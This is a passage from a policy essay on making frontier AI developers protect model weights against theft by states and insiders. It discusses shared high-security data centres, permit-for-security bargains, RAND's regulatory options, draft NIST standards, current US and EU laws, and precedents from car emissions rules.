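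A shared site is also more likely to be used than one built for a single company. Suppose four developers each have a 25 percent chance of needing an SL5 site in the next few years. A site built for one of them would probably go unused. If their needs are independent, there is a 68 percent chance that at least one will use a shared site, and a 26 percent chance that two or more will need it, perhaps at the same time. A sudden rise in the ability of all models, or a wave of thefts, would make all four need it at once, so the site would need spare capacity or rules about who goes first.

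After the pilots, the government would build full-scale data centres for tens of billions of dollars. It would own them, and companies would help run them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo also wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every three months, using break-ins, deception and unpublished software flaws. Commercial testers cannot legally or practically use all of these methods. The attacks would give buyers better evidence about which protections work, but the agencies would have to reveal some of their methods to the companies fixing the flaws.

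### Faster permits in return for security

IFP's proposal for Special Compute Zones would offer companies faster construction rather than money. The government would choose regions where companies could build data centres of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest AI clusters when IFP wrote. It would speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, developers and operators would have to protect their technology against the most sophisticated attackers.

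Saving time is worth much more to these companies than cheap electricity. IFP estimates that an H100 processor and its share of the data centre cost about $11,250 a year over four years, while its electricity costs about $550 a year. A 10 percent discount on power would save only $55 a year per processor. The Carnegie Endowment puts the cost of a year's delay at a 100-megawatt data centre at more than $500 million. If that cost grows in proportion to size, saving a year at a 5-gigawatt site would be worth over $25 billion, enough to pay for a great deal of security.

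The exchange is also well timed, because a company needs its permit before it builds, when walls and shielding are cheapest to change. Every company that wants a fast permit accepts the same terms, so investing in security no longer puts a company behind its competitors. IFP calls the current underinvestment in security a market failure and argues that its proposal would turn strong security into "a sensible commercial decision".

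The zones would not create the missing chips, since a site with a permit can still install only what chip makers sell. IFP describes a similar stalemate holding back nuclear power, where suppliers will not expand without firm orders and customers will not order until they trust the supply chain. Some of the legal tools IFP proposes could also be used for security products. The Defense Production Act lets the president put urgent orders ahead of others and offer loans or purchase agreements to expand production. IFP proposes to use it mainly for energy equipment and data centres, but a purchase agreement for protected chips would work the same way.

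The proposal also doesn't settle what companies would have to do. IFP lists seven existing security standards and schemes, including the top level of CMMC, but admits that together they are neither complete nor well targeted for AI data centres. The government would have to fill the gap with test attacks, guarded shipments and advice from intelligence agencies.

Companies could also refuse to accept security terms in exchange for permits and electricity. The government's bargaining power depends on both staying scarce. A developer that can generate power on its own site, or build in the Gulf states, may prefer to do that rather than accept the terms. Once a company has its permit and its power plant, the government needs a way to enforce the terms. IFP points to the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, which lets the Commerce Department take money back from companies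 that break the conditions of their funding.

The United States briefly tried a version of this exchange. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to find sites on their land for large AI data centres. Companies that leased the sites would have had to guard against physical, cyber and supply-chain threats, and help assess the national security risks of models developed there. IFP judged these terms too weak to protect strategically important technology. It also criticised the order for doing too little about slow permits and for requiring clean energy, which made the offer less attractive.

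President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, after six months. His replacement order still offered data centres faster permits and federal land, but did not require companies to protect model weights in return. His AI Action Plan, published the same day, recommended new technical standards for high-security data centres used by the military and intelligence agencies. A company that builds for ordinary customers can therefore get help with its permit without improving its security.

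### Objections to public support

Some of the money would go to very rich companies. The pneumococcal fund was criticized for this. Much of its money went to Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, and Médecins Sans Frontières argued that they didn't need the subsidy. In AI security, the reason to pay is that outsiders bear some of the losses. In the earlier example of a security threshold, spending $2 billion would save a developer $400 million and everyone else $3.6 billion. A subsidy of $1.6 billion would be just enough to make the developer go ahead, and the public would gain more than twice what it paid.

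A developer that would lose $5 billion or more from a theft would have spent the $2 billion anyway, so the subsidy would be wasted. The developer knows its own losses better than the government does and has a reason to understate them. A government can limit the waste by paying only for what a company would not buy for ordinary commercial reasons, or by keeping ownership of what it pays for, as in Nevo's data centres.

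Specifications also go out of date. CMMC took almost six years to get from an act of Congress to its first phase. AI chips change roughly every year, so a rule that took as long would describe hardware about six generations old. A specification will last longer if it names the attack to resist rather than a component, though compliance will be harder to test. The vaccine specification similarly named a share of infections rather than a particular vaccine.

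Government agencies have sometimes failed to protect their own secrets. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers, widely thought to be Chinese, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. Vetting staff for SL5 would produce similar files. In 2016 an employee stole a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools, and an internal review concluded that the agency might never have noticed the theft if WikiLeaks had not published them. Public ownership therefore doesn't guarantee SL5, and a data centre that held several companies' models would be an unusually attractive target. The agencies' experience of such attacks is still valuable, since few companies know that they have faced one.

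A supplier's most serious objection is that a later government can cancel what this one promises. A protected chip would take years to develop, and the Biden order lasted six months. Donors to the pneumococcal fund dealt with this problem by signing binding agreements, and the World Bank agreed to pay even if a donor was late or defaulted. In 2004 the US Congress also set aside ten years of funding in advance, $5.6 billion in total, to buy medicines and vaccines against biological and other attacks. Companies therefore knew that the money existed, although VaxGen never received most of its share.

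Nothing comparable exists for SL5, and the defence budget was unsettled in November 2026. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports a growing risk that Congress will fund the Pentagon for a whole year through a continuing resolution, which extends the previous year's budget. Such resolutions normally forbid new programmes, so a secure data centre might have to wait another year for its first contract even if both parties supported it.

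## Common standards and legal requirements

A legal security requirement for all frontier developers would not need a purchasing budget, and it would apply to companies that sell nothing to the government. It could also cover models that a developer keeps for its own research.

A rule changes what each company expects its rivals to do, while a purchase rewards only the companies that accept its terms. In the assurance game between two developers, each adopted strict security only if it was more than 75 percent sure that the other would. A rule that both expect the government to enforce could make them that sure. In the prisoner's dilemma, the penalty for abstaining had to exceed 3 points to make adoption the better choice. If inspectors catch only half of the companies that break the rule, the penalty has to exceed 6 points.

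Suppliers can also use a rule to predict what developers will have to buy. The hypothetical chip maker needed at least a 40 percent chance of selling 50,000 protected chips before it would develop them without an order. Suppose it sees a 70 percent chance that legislators will keep a requirement for such chips, and a 50 percent chance that the regulator will then enforce it on time. The combined chance is 35 percent, so it doesn't develop them. If the regulator hires its inspectors early and raises the chance of enforcement to 80 percent, the combined chance rises to 56 percent and the project is worthwhile. A law that required only "appropriate" security would not help the chip maker even if enforcement were certain, because developers could comply with products they already own.

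### How earlier American rules worked

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared American security rules for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The text refers to seven cases, but the overview lists eight, including a scheme for cloud services that is missing from the later comparison. The researchers also held 17 interviews between January and March 2025, but they spoke to few current employees of AI companies, and some officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. Public data was too limited to show which rules best prevent attacks, so the study provides more evidence on whether companies comply.

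It concludes that a set of rules needs four elements:

- an organisation with enough legal authority, staff and expertise to run it
- clear requirements for what companies must protect
- a way to check whether they do so
- consequences for those that don't

For decades, the electricity industry had no legal authority to enforce its reliability standards. In 1965 a failure in Ontario cut off power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Utilities share power when demand is high, so one that neglects its equipment can cause blackouts for the others. An industry body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), wrote voluntary standards, but some utilities did not fully follow them. NERC itself asked for stronger powers, and in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history, Congress let it penalise utilities.

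NERC still develops the standards, and a federal commission approves them. Auditors check that utilities comply, and violators can face fines. But a 2019 review by Congress's audit office found that the industry's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards body. This suggests that companies in a weakest-link system may want someone to force the others to comply, but will write fairly mild rules for themselves.

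Card companies responded to widespread fraud by creating the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, without waiting for a law. It has 12 requirements for businesses that handle card data. Approved assessors check larger merchants, and automated scanners look for known flaws in their networks. Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some scanners missed known flaws, so merchants with serious weaknesses received certificates. The retailer Target passed its assessment about two months before thieves began stealing card numbers from it in 2013. The thieves broke into its network with login details stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor.

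The study argues that even industry-led schemes depend on powers that a government has authorised. But the card companies enforce their rules mainly through private contracts with banks, which pass the terms on to merchants. A shop that can't accept cards loses many of its customers. Cloud companies could in principle refuse to rent machines to insecure AI developers in the same way, but they would be turning away some of their largest customers.

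The Defense Department at first let contractors certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently use the required controls. Some lacked multifactor login, which RAND's scale already expects at SL1. The department then planned to require independent assessments of many contractors in the second phase of CMMC, but it suspended that phase in July 2026.

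Inspectors also need enough time to do their work. FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, took so long to handle applications that some agencies used services it had not approved. The health department, which oversees the privacy of medical records at more than a million organisations, at one point had only 60 investigators. Frontier AI would be easier to oversee because it has far fewer developers. With 60 investigators, a regulator could assign six to each of ten developers, although few people know enough about both AI systems and state espionage to do the job.

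### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues describe three possible sets of security rules for AI and a fourth option based on voluntary cooperation with the government.

| Option | Companies covered | Protection it would require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by a government regulator | All developers, with stricter duties for those that use more computing power in training | Up to about SL4 | Highest cost to the industry |
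| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Up to SL5 for secret data | Doesn't cover developers that avoid government work |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Developers that join | Whatever the members agree on | Little reason to join or to set strict rules |
| Voluntary cooperation | None by obligation | None | Uneven adoption |

According to the study, the regulator would set the highest bar for security and could best protect models against states, but its standards would probably be roughly equivalent to SL3 and SL4. Only the option for federal use includes SL5, for models that analyse secret intelligence or inform military decisions. A maker of SL5 equipment would therefore get a clearer specification from the government's needs as a customer than from the broader law.

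To check compliance, the regulator's staff would inspect developers' sites, and specialists from the National Security Agency or the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could try to break in. Developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours. The strictest duties would apply to developers that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model.

The penalties in the study's example might still be too small. Fines for the most serious violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, but the total might be limited to 2 percent of a company's annual revenue. If strict security costs $600 million a year, as in the earlier example of a developer with a small government contract, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would save money by breaking the rule, because its fines under that cap could not exceed $400 million. The maximum fine would exceed the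 cost of compliance only for developers with more than $30 billion in revenue.

The regulator's power to stop training or deployment would be a stronger threat, because a company that stops may lose its lead. But the study found that existing regulators rarely use severe penalties and usually give companies time to correct problems. Its example for AI allows 30 days to fix a critical failure. That is reasonable for a problem like an unlocked server room, but fixing the problem does not recover weights that someone has already copied.

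An industry consortium would face more basic difficulties. It would have to threaten to expose members that broke the rules, which might discourage companies from joining. But its members know their own systems, so it could be better at choosing effective measures, and they might follow rules more carefully if they had written them themselves. A consortium is therefore a plausible way to spread existing good practice, but it is less likely to commit its members to buying an expensive product that none of them has yet agreed to install.

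### Standards for AI data centres

A regulator or buyer can act faster if it can refer to an existing standard. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, examined how well widely used security standards fit large data centres that train frontier models. It concluded that the standards work well for the environments they were written for, but were not written with AI training in mind.

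An ordinary data centre can inspect much of its traffic at the boundary, but most traffic in a training cluster flows between its own processors, in volumes that normal inspection tools can't handle. The cluster also regularly saves copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, so that training can resume after a failure. A thief could take any of these portable copies, yet existing standards do not adequately cover how to protect them.

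FAI also found that standards rarely require enough protection against electronic emissions outside classified sites. Because only a few companies make the main AI hardware, buyers have little power to demand better security. FAI recommends starting with the strictest of NIST's general control sets and adding requirements for AI. In the meantime, companies could treat checkpoint storage as a highly sensitive system, which does not require new technology.

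The RAND study found similar gaps when it compared 126 measures from SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance. The measures without detailed standards included monitoring every use of the weights, confidential computing for weights and four independent layers of defence. Mitch and colleagues recommend that the government and industry build prototypes and run pilots to find out what a standard should require. No one can write a standard for an unproven protection without some research first, so the standard can't be the only source of demand for that research.

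NIST's draft SP 800-239 responds to a call for such standards in President Trump's AI Action Plan. Guo and Tomlinson published it on 27 July 2026, and NIST accepted comments until 25 September. The draft covers the computing environment, meaning the systems people use to gain access, manage the machines, run AI workloads and store data. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a related project, although several of these take the longest to change. NIST held separate sessions on facilities and supply chains at its July workshop, but the draft doesn't give builders a specification for these areas that they can use now.

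Guo and Tomlinson recommend hardware that verifies software before running it, confidential computing, repeated checks on users and devices, and human approval for critical actions. They also mention limiting how fast data can enter and leave some high-security centres. Their suggestions are broadly similar to those in the SL5 draft, but they don't state which attackers a system must withstand or how to test it, so chip makers could claim to follow them while offering very different levels of protection. The SL5 draft describes itself as groundwork for later guidelines, and private companies are free to ignore it.

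Voluntary guidance can become compulsory. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that contractors and cloud services must follow NIST's general catalogue of security controls to get certain federal work. The firm expects that the new draft guidance could enter contracts in the same way. It also says the draft emphasises the duties of data-centre operators more than those of their tenants or the models' owners. If that emphasis remains, operators would have a reason to ask chip makers for better protection even if their tenants have not.

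The same alert encourages companies to comment so that the final text gives them "adequate flexibility". This is sensible advice for the firm's clients, who may know cheaper ways to reach the same result. But each choice a standard leaves open makes it harder for a supplier to predict what customers will buy. NIST (2025) was also developing a separate AI profile for its cybersecurity framework and AI additions to its control catalogue, so suppliers had several unfinished documents to follow.

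### What current rules require

The laws now in place or about to take effect mostly require companies to manage security and explain how they do it.

| Rule | What it asks | Consequence of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
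| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights, and follow what they publish | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework similar to California's | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None in law, because the accord is voluntary |

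The EU's code of practice is the most detailed standard, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside criminals and disloyal staff. The code also mentions "other expected threat actors" but does not specifically require protection against the most capable states. A developer that named those states might not be able to keep its promise, so it has a reason to choose a more modest goal.

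The code lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, such as keeping a register of all copies, encrypting them and, where appropriate, using confidential computing. Companies may use other measures instead if they achieve the same objectives. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for these models in August 2026 and issued requests for information that month. Such requests can reveal weak security, but they don't give chip makers a specification for new products.

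California's law lets each developer choose its own level of security. A company that publishes a plan to stop only criminals, and carries it out, has met the requirement to describe how it secures its weights. The theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident under the law only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a model and use it secretly without the developer having to report a critical safety incident.

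The Associated Press reported on the White House accord in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An outside auditor could help in an assurance game by making a company's promises more credible to its rivals. But without a common standard to audit against, the auditor may only confirm that the company follows its own policy.

*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to give AI companies the same status as industries such as energy, with CISA as the lead agency. The status would give them access to federal services and tools and could improve cooperation, but it would not by itself oblige any company to buy stronger protection.

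None of the four rules in the table requires a protection that nobody yet sells. The EU code comes closest because it refers to confidential computing, but chip makers already sell a version of that, which does not stop physical attacks. The rules may increase sales of existing products, and a developer that has to publish its plans may discover weaknesses it wants to fix. But a supplier deciding whether to spend $400 million on a tamper-resistant chip would find that none of the rules requires one. Congress's plan for defence contracts comes nearer, but it has no specification yet.

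### Requiring a product before it exists

Legislators have sometimes required new technology before anyone sold it. In 1960 California passed a law requiring exhaust controls on new cars, to take effect about a year after a state board approved two suitable devices. James Krier and Edmund Ursin describe what followed in *Pollution and Policy* (1977). Carmakers said they couldn't be ready before the 1967 models. When the board approved four devices from outside suppliers in 1964, the carmakers announced that they could fit their own systems to the 1966 models.

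The rule gave outside suppliers a reason to invest before they had customers, but it did not guarantee them sales, because the carmakers mostly met the requirement with their own technology. The rule also meant the carmakers would benefit if nobody developed a device. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. If a rule for AI took effect only once protected chips were available, developers would have a similar reason to let a joint research programme move slowly.

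In 1970, Congress ordered a 90 percent cut in carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel emissions from new cars by the 1975 model year. The government postponed the full limits, which took effect several years late, but most new American cars that model year had catalytic converters. The deadline still helped create a large market for them.

Regulators were able to measure the gases in car exhaust, and they could regulate radio shielding in a similar way by requiring a specific reduction in the signal by a date several years ahead. A chip's resistance to tampering is much harder to measure, so a law might instead require protected chips two years after government specialists have tried and failed to break into products from two different suppliers. Developers would not face an impossible deadline, but they could still gain from slow progress unless companies outside their control were able to supply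 the chips.

A fixed date for SL5 would send suppliers a stronger signal but carry a greater risk. If the technology was not ready by then, the government would have to stop some AI development or postpone the rule. Suppliers would expect it to postpone, and the more they expected this, the less they would invest. Requiring shielding and controls on outgoing data first, and protected chips later, would reduce the chance of having to postpone everything at once.

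### Objections to binding rules

Critics of detailed standards worry that companies will follow the wording without becoming secure. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that precise rules for classified work were easier to follow because they left little room for doubt. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid, and a security expert warned that organisations could treat them as boxes to tick. A rule that specifies only the result, such as preventing states from stealing model weights, avoids this problem but is hard to enforce. An inspector who finds no sign of theft may not know whether the defence worked or the thief hid the evidence.

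Standards can also lock in whatever vendors are selling when the standards are written. NIST is testing a faster way to produce early drafts of AI standards, but the RAND study warns that moving quickly may fix methods in place before anyone knows which work best. Slow revision also keeps old methods in place. The government did not review or update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them. Passing an audit against an old standard may also make it harder to persuade a company's managers to spend more on security.

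Strict rules cost smaller companies a larger share of their revenue. If compliance cost $600 million a year, a developer with $60 billion in annual revenue would spend 1 percent of it on compliance, while one with $2 billion would spend 30 percent. Mitch and colleagues report that security rules have discouraged some small businesses from defence work. A limit based on computing power would spare many small AI companies the heaviest duties, but it might miss a dangerous model if training became much more efficient. Small developers that reached the limit could rent space in a shared secure facility, if one existed.

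One objection is that developers abroad may not have to follow the same rules. Suppose strict security slows an American developer's work by 20 percent, so that it loses 2.4 months of progress a year. Suppose also that its closest foreign rival is six months behind and that a theft would let the rival catch up at once. The security then preserves more of the lead than it loses only if it reduces the yearly chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points. With a 12-month lead, the threshold is 20 points. The objection is therefore strongest when the leading countries are close in progress or when the security doesn't work well. It applies less to a rule that only requires companies to develop the protections and keep them ready.
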